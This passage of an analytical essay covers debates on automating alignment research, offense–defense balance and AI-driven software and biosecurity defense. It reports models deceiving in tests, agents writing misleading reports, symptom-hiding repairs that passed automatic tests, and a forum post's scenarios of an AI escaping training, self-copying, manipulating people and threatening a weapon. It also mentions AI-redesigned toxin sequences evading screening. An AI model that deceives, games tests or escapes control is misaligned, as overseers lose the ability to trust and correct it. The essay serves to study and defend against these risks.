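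Developers cannot safely test for scheming directly, so they must rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply. They must also combine many results that may share the same mistake. Both are fuzzy tasks, with no clear criterion of success, and people make systematic errors on them. Bowkis and colleagues compare these errors to the nineteenth-century belief that light travels through an invisible substance called the ether. Physicists abandoned that idea after experiments and a better theory, but a company that wrongly believes its superintelligence is safe might not get the chance to correct its mistake.

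People make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's errors to be harder to spot. Training rewards work that convinces reviewers, so it tends to remove only the errors they notice. Suppose an AI's research contains 80 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 95 percent, and 20 subtle ones, of which they catch 10 percent. They find 78 errors and miss 22. If further training eliminates all the obvious errors, they find two and miss 18. The research now looks almost flawless to reviewers, but they miss nearly as many errors as before.

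AI systems also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. An agent might name a scheming test "scheming_test.py", and the model would then know from the file name that it was being tested. Agents also produce so much research that reviewers will be under pressure to check it quickly.

The 2026 experiments support parts of this argument. None of the researchers in the April study foresaw the agents' tricks, and Epoch's agents wrote misleading reports with few directly false statements. But people caught these problems, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. They worry about later systems, whose work will be harder to follow.

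Training agents on research that people can check might also give them good judgment about research that is harder to check, but the only direct way to confirm this is to check that research too.

### Leike's case for optimism

Jan Leike, the former Superalignment leader now at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that the problem increasingly looks solvable. In early 2025, he worried that heavier use of reinforcement learning was making models deceptive. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 deceived people at record rates in tests. By November, Opus 4.5 scored far better in alignment audits than the models Anthropic had released in May. Simple measures accounted for much of the improvement. For example, adding a modest amount of training data nearly eliminated harmful behavior in Anthropic's tests of models acting as agents.

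Leike does not think these methods will work on a superintelligence, because they depend on people being able to read and understand what a model does. But he argues that developers don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. They only need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. They should be able to understand its work, since it would be about as capable as they are in their field. The model could then solve the rest of the problem if people could eventually have solved it themselves.

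He admits that his group made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, though it focused on them for much of the year. He thinks automated researchers can compensate by trying many ideas and replicating the most interesting results. He also says his team spends only a small part of its time on decisions that require good research taste.

The August study supports his argument about the search for training methods. The agents did not need especially good taste because they could make about 150 attempts and use a benchmark to see which ones worked. His argument is weaker about judging whether a model is safe. Repeating an experiment exposes lucky results, but not a false assumption that every repetition shares. The time a decision takes is also a poor measure of its importance, since an hour spent choosing the wrong experiment can waste a month.

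Bowkis and colleagues worry about mistakes that look like good research. A defender of the plan could answer that people will keep reviewing the most important results for some time, and can correct an agent's instructions when they see the same mistake again. This would help only with mistakes the reviewers recognize.

Both sides think that AI can do much of the experimental work and that nobody has solved the hard fuzzy tasks. They need not disagree about current models either. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from an internal Anthropic document, also describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned". Another year of good audit results would therefore do little to settle the dispute, which is mainly about whether developers can safely hand over more of the research before AI systems have shown good judgment on questions that people struggle to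 check.

### Testing the assessments themselves

Bowkis and colleagues propose a contest in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. They also propose having nonexperts supervise AI on tasks that experts can judge. The nonexperts would stand in for humans overseeing a more capable system, and the experts could afterward assess how well they had done.

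A larger contest could test whole safety assessments. An independent group would train several hundred small models and give half of them a hidden aim. Some of these aims would violate a common assumption about how models behave. Automated researchers would then investigate every model and estimate the probability that it had a hidden aim. People would review only the final reports. A team of experienced researchers would assess a sample of the same models.

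If about one in twenty of the models that the agents rated at 5 percent turned out to have a hidden aim, Leike's plan would look much safer. If the agents were confidently wrong whenever the common assumption failed, and the reviewers did not notice, that would be the failure Bowkis and colleagues describe. Planted aims may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident, so a bad result would be more informative than a good one. The organizers could also give a third team the inspection tools but no general agents, which would show how much of the work people could do with better tools alone.

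## Whether defense must be as broad as attack

A company that aligned its own models perfectly would still not protect anyone from an AI that somebody else built or misused. The world would need other defenses, and a common argument holds that narrow tools cannot provide them:

1. An attacker needs only one open path.
2. A general AI can search every path, including flawed software, careless employees and badly guarded money.
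3. A narrow tool guards only one path.
4. Defenders therefore need an AI as general as the attacker.

The first premise describes a real disadvantage. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) notes that an attacker needs only one intrusion and can concentrate on one path, while the defender has to divide resources among all of them. But the conclusion doesn't follow from this alone, because twenty narrow tools could guard twenty paths. It would follow only if there were also too many paths to guard, or if nobody could list them in advance.

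### Alternatives and chains

An attack surface is the set of paths an attacker could use to try to do harm. Suppose there are twenty independent paths, and defenders have a 95 percent chance of closing each one. Their chance of closing all twenty is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent, so an attacker who can search every path has about a 64 percent chance of finding one open. To cut that to 5 percent, the defenders would need about a 99.7 percent chance of closing each path.

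Now suppose there is only one path, with five stages. The attacker has to break into a network, obtain an administrator's password, find the right files, copy them and get out unnoticed. If the defenders stop half of the attempts that reach each stage, about 3 percent of attacks succeed (0.5^5). Together, these defenses work much better than the ones in the first example, even though each is far worse on its own.

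The first kind of attack gives the attacker several alternatives, while the second requires completing every stage in a chain. Most real attacks involve both. An attacker who could try 20 different five-stage chains would have a 47 percent chance of completing at least one. An attacker who could keep retrying a single chain, with the same odds each time, would have a 50 percent chance of succeeding within 22 attempts. Layers of defense therefore work best when a failed attempt leaves the attacker worse off, for example by alerting the defenders.

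AI could greatly reduce the skilled labor needed to attempt a cyberattack. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) argues that a shortage of skilled people has limited the number of attacks, because most steps needed a human operator and vulnerable companies far outnumber trained attackers. If AI can do those steps, companies that were never worth attacking may become targets.

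### When defenses fail together

Those calculations assume that each defense succeeds or fails independently. If the defenses all succeed or fail together, the results change in opposite directions.

| Defenses | Attack succeeds if failures are independent | Attack succeeds if all fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty alternative paths, each closed 95% of the time | 64% | 5% |
| One path with five stages, each stopping half of attempts | 3% | 50% |

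A building with twenty outside doors is safer if they all have the same good lock, because a burglar who can't pick one can't pick any of them. But when a vault is behind five doors in a row, the last four add almost no protection if they have the same lock as the first.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven methods of aligning AI against seven general ways they could fail, and tentatively concludes that the methods share many of these failures. A mediocre method that fails for unusual reasons may therefore add more protection than a better one that fails for the same reasons as the rest.

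The same problem affects defensive tools that all use one general model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a company that uses the same model to write software, defend it and test it. If the model has a blind spot, it may write a flaw, fail to notice attacks on it, and never test for it. The paper also cites evidence that different models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. This is a reason to train some narrow models separately, even where a general model performs better, because a second system is most useful as a check when it makes different mistakes from the first.

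### Persuasion, money and law

The case for broad defense is more convincing when the attacker can do more than exploit software. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a forum post, considers an AI that breaks into servers to copy itself, manipulates people into helping, and hires others with money from hacked accounts. A tool that finds software bugs would not help against the manipulation, and one that detects fraud might miss the hacking.

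The post's "single domain theorem" states that the whole defense fails if an attacker can win in one domain that is sufficient for taking over. This is true almost by definition, so the dispute is about whether any single domain is sufficient. In the post's own example, an AI escapes from its training environment, persuades someone to copy it to a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon, and threatens to do so again. Each step depends on the one before, so better security at the laboratory, a more suspicious accomplice, or a weapon with no network connection could stop the attack.

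According to the post, defenders also have to obey the law, which limits what each kind of defender can do. A private security company can protect its clients' systems but has little right to act on anyone else's. Police can step in only after someone breaks a law on their territory, so they could not stop an AI that gained power through legal persuasion. An army or intelligence service could act abroad, at the risk of starting a war. The owner of a dangerous AI may also refuse to believe it is dangerous. Defenders do have some advantages, including legitimate funding, public trust and help from the authorities.

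These restrictions are a serious problem but a poor argument for building a general defender, because a security company with a superintelligent AI would have no more right to enter a stranger's server than one with a simple scanner. They are a reason to prefer defenses that owners can install on their own property before an attack.

Buterin prefers such defenses too. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he criticizes a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which a misaligned AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. He wants more technology to "armor the sheep" and less to "hunt down all the wolves", partly because a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system and use it to attack. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo agrees that armor is preferable but doubts that it is always feasible. For example, societies deal with murder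 mainly by catching murderers, since they can't give everyone body armor.

In the same discussion, the AI researcher Abram Demski objects that a superintelligence would probably find a better way to kill people than any that humans can think of. Tools designed for known attacks would be useless against that attack, and people cannot assign a tool to an attack they have not imagined. This is a better reason for wanting a general defender than anything in the original four steps.

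### Chokepoints

A chokepoint is a step that many different attacks must pass through. If all the paths in the twenty-path example lead to the same final step, and the defenders have a 90 percent chance of blocking it, the attacker's chance of success falls from 64 percent to about 6 percent. Without the chokepoint, the defenders would have to make failures about fifteen times rarer on each of the twenty paths to get the same result.

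A defense at a chokepoint can stop attackers much more general than itself, and sometimes attacks that nobody foresaw. Buterin gives the example of an airborne disease. He guesses that better ventilation, filters and germ-killing lamps could cut transmission by a factor of four, prompt warnings to infected people by three, and stronger immune defenses by one and a half, for a combined factor of 18. A disease that would have spread from each patient to 15 others would then spread to fewer than one on average, and the outbreak would die out. The figures are rough, but clean air should help against any airborne disease, including new ones.

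Chokepoints are easier to find in the physical world. Murphy and Stone point out that making a biological weapon requires access to a laboratory and making a radiological weapon requires radioactive material, while a criminal can launch a cyberattack from a laptop. The shortage of skilled attackers may have been the closest thing cybersecurity had to a chokepoint, and AI is removing it. Defenders also have to make sure there is no way around a chokepoint. Lamps and filters don't protect against contaminated food, so other layers of defense are still necessary.

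### How the balance changes with investment

Better AI helps attackers and defenders alike, and the effect on security depends on how much of the attack surface the defenders already cover. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, model a program with N hidden flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender independently finds and repairs D. On average, the attacker ends up with this many usable flaws:

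A × (N − D) / N

Suppose there are 100 flaws. If each side finds 10, the defender will on average have repaired only one of the attacker's 10, leaving nine usable. If each side finds 50, the attacker has 25 usable flaws. If each finds 90, the attacker has nine again, and if each finds all 100, the attacker has none. Equal improvements on both sides help the attacker until each finds half the flaws, and help the defender after that.

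Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of a ground invasion, where the defender eventually has enough troops to hold the whole border. They expect the pattern wherever a fully defended point is safe, the defender can eventually defend every point fully, the attacker can exploit gaps before then, and an attack that fails at every point fails as a whole.

Missile defense probably fails the second condition, because interceptors would get in each other's way before they were dense enough to block every missile. If each side fires 10 missiles and each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of hitting its target, one missile gets through on average. If each side fires 1,000, about 100 get through. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* argues that technologies have no fixed balance between offense and defense, and that strategy and politics largely determine their effects.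 Even a purely defensive weapon can make rivals less secure.

In the software model, the defender also benefits if both sides tend to find the same flaws. AI tools may make this more likely, since two companies' AI bug finders probably resemble each other more than two human experts do. This similarity helps a defender who is racing an attacker to find flaws, although it hurts a defender who relies on layers of defense.

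*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) proves that defenders who keep testing and repairing an AI system will eventually cover every possible attack under certain conditions. The number of possible attacks must be finite, nobody can add new flaws, repairs must last, and each unsolved attack must have at least some fixed chance of being found in every round. With 1,000 attacks and a 1 percent chance of finding each one per round, the defenders can be 99 percent sure of finishing within 1,152 rounds. With a million attacks, they need only 1,843 rounds, but they would have to find up to 10,000 attacks in the first round.

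If the attack surface keeps growing, defenders may eventually stop each attack and still never be safe, because there may always be a newer one they have not found. This is a realistic concern for general models, which gain new weaknesses as developers let them read longer texts and use more tools. For example, an attacker can hide instructions in a document that an AI assistant reads for its user. A general AI used as a guard could have the same weakness, so it could open a new path for attack while closing others. A small program with one function and few updates is much easier to defend completely.

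None of this helps organizations that neglect their defenses. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is uncertain whether AI will help attackers or defenders more, and that the answer depends partly on funding and on who gets access to the models.

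### Putting the tools together

Defenders could still cover many attack paths with a set of limited tools, much as Carlsmith expects safety to come from many separate improvements. Someone would have to choose the tools, notice what they leave uncovered, and recognize attacks that no single tool would flag. For example, one attack might combine an ordinary-looking payment at a bank, a new contractor at a hospital, and a polite email that passes a filter.

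The forum post on multipolar worlds describes an invented logistics AI that passes its safety tests, then secretly plants copies of itself in supporting systems and gains some access to control systems at partner warehouses. A security tool detects unusual network traffic, and a separate monitor flags the AI's excessive use of computing power. A crisis team, with help from analytical software, connects the two warnings and isolates the AI's servers. The story is not evidence that this would work, but it gives a fair picture of what coordination involves. The team has to understand networks, logistics and the law, and persuade several companies to act.

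Coordinating the portfolio is therefore a general task, but it does not necessarily require a general agent. Armies and health agencies already combine specialists' knowledge under human command. People can approve some responses in advance, such as disconnecting any server that starts copying itself, and a simple program can then carry them out in seconds. They could also have a general model compare alerts and search for gaps without giving it the power to act. This bounded use seems the most promising answer to Demski's objection, because a general model might imagine attacks that people would not. Strictly narrow models probably could not do this part of the work.

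Breadth would not help a defender whose AI was too far behind. Kokotajlo fears that AIs defending against a misaligned superintelligence would lose if they lagged by six months. Tom Davidson replies that a takeover would require physical infrastructure that takes years to build, so a six-month lag seems tolerable. Drexler, in his work at the Future of Humanity Institute, argues that superintelligence gives an agent little advantage over well-prepared defenders, which partly supports Davidson. But if the leading AIs are all misaligned, as Kokotajlo and Demski fear, they could secretly supply poor defenses, and even a large set of their tools would fail all at once.

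### Evidence from attacks

Investigators could test whether defense must be as broad as attack by studying what attackers do after defenders close a popular route. If attackers switch to another route and succeed as often as before, the routes are alternatives, and defenders need to cover more of them. If successful attacks become rarer and stay rare, the defenders have probably found a chokepoint. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* points out that deaths in war are a poor measure of whether attack or defense has the advantage. A weapon that nobody can defend against may kill few people because everyone is afraid to use it.

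Defenders can also estimate how close they are to finding every flaw. If one team finds 40 flaws in a program, another finds 50, and 20 appear on both lists, the first team found 40 percent of the second team's flaws. If it found the same share of all flaws, there are about 100, and the two teams together have found 70. The true number will be higher if the teams use similar tools, because both will tend to miss the same flaws. If defenders found a steadily growing share of flaws, and found them faster than developers added new ones, that would support the hope that more investment eventually favors defense.

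A more direct test would have a general AI attack two copies of the same organization in a sealed network, with actors playing the employees and suppliers. People with a set of limited tools would defend one copy, and a general agent with the same budget and legal powers would defend the other. The case for broad defense would be much stronger if the agent repeatedly stopped attacks that combined hacking, fraud and persuasion while the people noticed them too late. If the two did about equally well, or the attacker often got in by deceiving the agent, it would be hard to justify giving a general agent control of the defense.

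## Software security: contest systems and general models

Nobody has tried that experiment on a whole organization, but the US defense agency DARPA has run a large contest in one part of defense, finding and repairing software flaws. In the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in August 2025, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, is the main example of a different approach, using a powerful general model to search the world's most important software for flaws.

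### The AI Cyber Challenge

The organizers planted flaws in real open-source programs written in C and Java, such as the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyzer Wireshark. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analyze the contest's code, logs and results. They explain that people made most of the flaws by hand so that language models could not have seen them in training. To prove it had found a flaw, a system had to submit an input that made the program fail. A repair that stopped the failure and left the program working could earn three times as many points. Slow answers lost up to half their value, and too many wrong ones lowered a team's score.

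Together, the seven systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Teams took an average of 45 minutes to submit a repair and spent an average of about $152 per competition task, which is not the same as the cost per repaired flaw.

The systems found 54 of the planted flaws. Some accounts give this as 77 percent and others as 86 percent, because DARPA first announced that the contest had 70 planted flaws and later corrected this to 63. The systems repaired 43 flaws, which is 68 percent of the 63 planted and 80 percent of the 54 found.

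The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 when it announced the winners, while Zhang and colleagues, working later from the full contest database, counted 25. Zhang and colleagues may have included failures that nobody had examined by August 2025, or counted separately some flaws that DARPA had merged. DARPA counted 11 repairs to real flaws, and Zhang and colleagues counted 12.

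### Specialized agents, general agents and fuzzing

All seven systems used general language models, so the contest did not compare narrow tools with general ones. Zhang and colleagues came closer by testing three simple methods on the same 63 flaws.

The first was fuzzing, which means feeding a program altered inputs until one makes it fail. A fuzzer needs no language model and has no other use, so it is about as narrow as a security tool can be. Fuzzing found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, where inputs often have to follow a detailed format that random changes break. The total of 34 somewhat overstates fuzzing's ability, because the organizers had made many of the C flaws easy to find to test repair.

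The other two methods were agents that repaired flaws. One was purpose-built, with instructions written for repair work and a search tool that follows the structure of code. The other was Claude Code, a general programming assistant. Both ran on the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For each flaw, both received an input that triggered it and a report on the resulting failure. Over three attempts, the purpose-built agent fixed 31 flaws and Claude Code fixed 33.

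| Method | Job | Flaws, out of 63 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fuzzing | Finding | 34 |
| Seven contest systems together | Finding | 54 |
| Purpose-built agent, given a failing input | Repairing | 31 |
| General coding agent, given a failing input | Repairing | 33 |
| Seven contest systems together | Repairing | 43 |

The two agents fixed 28 of the same flaws, so a difference of two is no reason to prefer either. The purpose-built agent cost $222 to run, compared with $120 for the other. Specialized instructions and tools therefore added little here, though the purpose-built agent was deliberately simple. The comparison does not show whether a narrow model could do the work, because both agents relied on the same general model.

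Both agents also produced many incorrect repairs that passed every automatic test. Human reviewers rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 passing repairs and 26 of the purpose-built agent's 57. Some of the rejected repairs hid the symptom, for example by stopping an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds without correcting the cause. One repair to an image library prevented the crash but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colors. It is easy to check whether a repair stops a crash, but the repair must also preserve the program's intended behavior, which a project's tests rarely cover completely.

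The full contest systems found 22 flaws that plain fuzzing missed. Zhang and colleagues credit this mainly to language models, which could read the code and work out what kind of input would reach the flaw, such as a PDF file with a form embedded in it. One team added almost nothing but a language model to plain fuzzing and found several of these flaws. In 15 of the 22 cases, the system was examining a recent change to the code, which narrowed the search.

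The systems also repaired 16 flaws that neither simple agent could fix, but failed on nine that at least one of the agents had fixed in the laboratory. These failures often had mundane causes. Two of the strongest systems stopped working partway through the contest. The winner, Team Atlanta, allowed 30 minutes per repair, and building Wireshark used up most of that time. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied only the simple methods would have finished in the top three. Many of them work at Georgia Tech, which was part of Team Atlanta, but this estimate does not favor that team.

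The quality of repairs varied widely. About 84 percent of Team Atlanta's were correct, compared with 23 percent for the least accurate of the stronger teams. More accurate systems tended to test each repair against several failing inputs, fuzz the repaired program, or have a language model criticize failed attempts. The second-placed team, Trail of Bits, avoided the most expensive models because it believed cheaper ones would suffice if people divided the work into small steps. Its result is modest evidence that dividing the work well can partly make up for a weaker model.

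General models have improved a great deal since then. The best score on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20 percent at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The contest is therefore better evidence about how to combine tools than about what today's models can do alone.

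### Project Glasswing

Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public at first because it had no safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. It gave the model to about 50 partners so they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. This is close to Carlsmith's recommendation to use general models for defense first.

By May 22, 2026, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with the older model Claude Opus 4.6. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Outsiders cannot check most of these results because companies usually repair their own software privately.

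Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and has published more detail about the results. The model rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical severity. By May, reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of those. They judged 91 percent to be real flaws and 62 percent to be real flaws of high or critical severity. One real flaw, in a cryptography library that billions of devices use, would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked legitimate.

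Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of this open-source work. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) quotes the dashboard's figures for reports and repairs as of May.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched upstream | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not yet patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

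A candidate is any crash or suspected flaw that the models produce, before anyone checks it. Maintainers are the people, often volunteers, who look after an open-source project. "Patched upstream" means they have released a fix, but many users may not have installed it. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 94.2 percent of them. Anthropic had also sent maintainers 3,225 findings without outside review.

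### The disputed figures

The security company VulnCheck draws a much harsher conclusion in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which compares the 37,966 candidates with the 217 marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings. Between September 8 and November 2, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidates, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15. VulnCheck also asks how 94.2 percent of findings can be valid when the ledger lists about 1,650 as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn. It traced 442 entries in the standard public catalog of vulnerabilities, about 0.5 percent of the year's total, to Anthropic and knew of only two that attackers had exploited.

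Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, replies that VulnCheck has misread the data. The dashboard counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a patch, while VulnCheck counts only the 217 marked "fixed" in the ledger. The 94.2 percent applies only to findings that outside firms reviewed, about 17 percent of the total, and Anthropic openly counts duplicates as valid. Both have a stake in the dispute, since VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Cornelißen runs a small AI bug-finding project that checks every flaw before reporting it.

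Cornelißen is right about the main number. Dividing repairs by all the candidates is also unfair, because maintainers cannot fix flaws nobody has reported to them. By November, they had repaired about 12 percent of the flaws Anthropic had reported, up from 6 percent in May. VulnCheck's reading of the duplicates is doubtful too. It takes them as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws first, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the label marks a finding that repeats another of Anthropic's own. In June, however, VulnCheck had better evidence of overlap with others' work. Some repairs in the ledger predated Anthropic's reports, and another company had already supplied a fix for a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

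The low number of exploited flaws could mean either that most of the flaws were unimportant, as VulnCheck suggests, or that defenders fixed the important ones before attackers found them.

The security expert Bruce Schneier raised other doubts in June. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the data "fishy", complained that Anthropic withheld the details, and noted that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. His point about patches was fair at the time, though the number of patched flaws has since grown more than sixfold. His complaint about secrecy remains partly valid. Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, which lets others confirm later that it did not rewrite the details but cannot show that the flaw is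 real.

Schneier gave no evidence for his claim about other models, and Mozilla's experience is evidence against it, although Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. If he is right, the most capable general model matters less to defense than Anthropic implies, which would strengthen the case for weaker and perhaps narrower tools.

### A maintainer's count

The best independent check comes from the curl project, whose lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, publishes his assessments. In November 2026, Anthropic's new scanning service sent the project 45 reported vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) says in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. Following the advice in the remaining report would have created the vulnerability it described.

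This does not contradict the 94.2 percent figure, because the service sends reports that no person has reviewed, and curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. VulnCheck cites an earlier count in which curl had decided that 19 of 34 reports did not describe vulnerabilities, but most of those 19 still described real bugs. Stenberg considers the reports good but "way too eager" to call a bug a vulnerability. In *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*, he mentions that Anthropic's models had also recently found a high-severity flaw in curl.

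Judging severity seems to be a general weakness. Cornelißen mentions an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 percent of a set of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent.

### Why repair is now the limit

After a flaw is found, someone has to reproduce it, judge its severity, check whether a fix already exists, and write a report. A maintainer then designs a repair, makes sure it breaks nothing else, and releases it for users to install. Anthropic's models have greatly reduced the work of finding flaws, but they have not done the same for these later steps.

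Between May 22 and November 2, the number of flaws reported to maintainers rose by about 21 a day, while the number patched rose by about three. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the 4,458 that remained, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. This estimate is rough because many of the reports are recent and Anthropic probably misses some patches that projects release without an announcement.

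A serious flaw that Mythos Preview finds takes two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to report more slowly. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg argues that maintainers can't simply ignore AI-generated reports, because the reports are usually correct, though far too long, and ignoring them would leave users vulnerable. But his *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) describes curl's main developers as overloaded. The project now handles all but the most serious reports in public, partly so that more people can help.

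Companies repair their own code much faster than open-source projects do. In the first three weeks of a separate Anthropic security product, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies being able to order their staff to fix their own software, while an open-source repair usually depends on a volunteer. A better bug finder would not add people to make open-source repairs, and by itself would lengthen the backlog.

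The laboratory comparison after DARPA's contest showed the same imbalance on a small scale. Running the two repair agents cost $341 in total, but checking their repairs by hand took two person-weeks.

### Whether a narrow tool could lift it

Narrow tools could take over some steps. If a report comes with an input that is supposed to crash the program, an ordinary script can run the program on that input and discard the report if it doesn't crash. This would not catch every false report, since some flaws cause no crash, but it would spare reviewers a lot of routine work. A fuzzer can test whether a repair holds by attacking the repaired program. The Shellphish team did this for five minutes after each repair in DARPA's contest, and every repair it submitted was correct, though Zhang and colleagues think its choice of flaws to repair also helped.

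Recognizing duplicates is hard. In one contest program, five separate flaws in the same function differed only by line number, and several systems treated them as one. Merging too much in this way hides real flaws, but a tool that merges too little sends maintainers the same report repeatedly. Anthropic had the latter problem and found that many of the flaws it had already reported were duplicates.

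Judging a flaw's severity and designing its repair require broader knowledge. Whether a crash matters depends on how people use the program and what an attacker could realistically control. A correct repair depends on what the program is meant to do, which its code may not fully show. In the contest, for example, a good repair for one flaw in Wireshark required knowing how a standard for industrial cameras assigns memory addresses. A model trained on code, documentation and past repairs might learn much of this, but it would need to cover nearly as many subjects as the software does.

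General models have not removed the limit either. Many of the reports to curl included a proposed fix. Stenberg says a few were almost exactly right, but people usually had to work through the long report and write the fix themselves. When he wrote his post, eleven of the reported bugs were still unfixed. The most useful tool would probably produce fewer and shorter reports, each with a fix that a maintainer could approve in minutes. Verified code would go further by preventing some flaws.

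The extra ability of a general model also creates risks, as the break-ins during security tests in 2026 showed. A fuzzer could damage a program that an operator mistakenly connected it to, but it could not look for a way into another company's network. A security team that uses a general model therefore has to secure the model as well as the software it examines. The same skills are useful to attackers, which is why Anthropic initially held back Mythos Preview.

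### A contest with a narrow entry

A new contest could settle much of this. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future organizers enter simple systems of their own for comparison, add a track for openly available models, and judge whether repairs are correct as well as whether they pass tests. Organizers could also train a model only on code, technical documentation, known flaws and their repairs, then compare it with a general model that cost the same to train and with the best general model available at any price. All three would use the same fuzzers and other tools, on flaws discovered after their training ended.

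Maintainers would judge the repairs without knowing which system wrote them, and the organizers would record how long each decision took. The main score would be correct repairs per hour of maintainer time. A few months later, investigators would check whether the repairs still worked.

If the narrow model did about as well as the best general model, defenders would have little reason to accept the dangers of a general one for this job. If it matched the general model of equal cost but fell far behind the best one, a cap like Aguirre's would weaken defenders, and its supporters would have to weigh that against the weaker attackers they expect under a ban. Failures mostly on repairs that depend on a program's purpose would suggest that the job requires breadth, while failures spread evenly over all kinds of flaws might only mean that the narrow model needed more training.

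## Biological defense: screening, surveillance and countermeasures

Biology already has narrow models, while developers would first have to train them for a software contest. Protein models such as AlphaFold learn from the sequences and shapes of proteins, and genome models learn from DNA. A biologist enters a sequence and gets back a prediction, or describes a target and gets back a design. These models are narrow in their abilities as well as their use, and they don't act on their own. Biological defense is therefore the best available test of whether such models can meet a strategic safety need.

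### Checking orders for DNA

Researchers who need a long stretch of DNA usually send its sequence to a supplier, which makes and ships the DNA. Murphy, Wheeler and Horvitz, in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, call this step a chokepoint because it is where a digital design becomes physical. Before filling the order, a careful supplier runs software that compares the sequence, and the protein it would produce, with a database of known pathogens and toxins. If there is a close match, an employee looks into what it means, who the customer is and why they want the DNA.

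AI design tools make such comparisons less reliable because they can propose proteins with unfamiliar sequences that might do the same thing as familiar ones. In 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and two colleagues sent AI-redesigned versions of a toxin's sequence to four DNA companies. Nearly all the redesigned sequences passed the screening, according to The Tech (2025).

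*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, a larger study led by Microsoft, appeared in *Science* in October 2025. It reports that thousands of redesigned sequences initially went undetected. The researchers then worked with the makers of the screening software to update it, and Donlon reports that the updated tools caught 97 percent of the most dangerous sequences. The 2023 test was separate, so its result is not strictly comparable with the 97 percent, but the improvement was clearly large. Nobody made the proteins, so it is unknown how many would have worked.

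Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four updated tools on much shorter pieces. Two reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA, and upgrades improved the other two. Horvitz still considers other approaches urgent to develop. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre points to the harder task of predicting which proteins that do not exist yet would be dangerous. A model trained on proteins is a natural tool for that.

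AI design tools could also label the designs they produce. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a Google DeepMind prototype that puts a hidden mark in AI-generated proteins without impairing their function. The mark could reassure a supplier about an unfamiliar sequence, but an attacker would presumably use a model that doesn't add one.

Nobody appears to have shown that a general model compares sequences better than this specialized software. Vetting customers is a broader task, so a general model might help there, within set limits and with an employee making the decision.

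### The law, and the suppliers that don't screen

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the American rules, which changed in November 2026. Mehta and Hopkins's *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026) describes the British and European rules.

| | Status in early December 2026 | Who must comply | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
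| United States | Policy issued November 5, in full force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, who must buy from certified suppliers | Loss of funding, and up to five years without eligibility for more |
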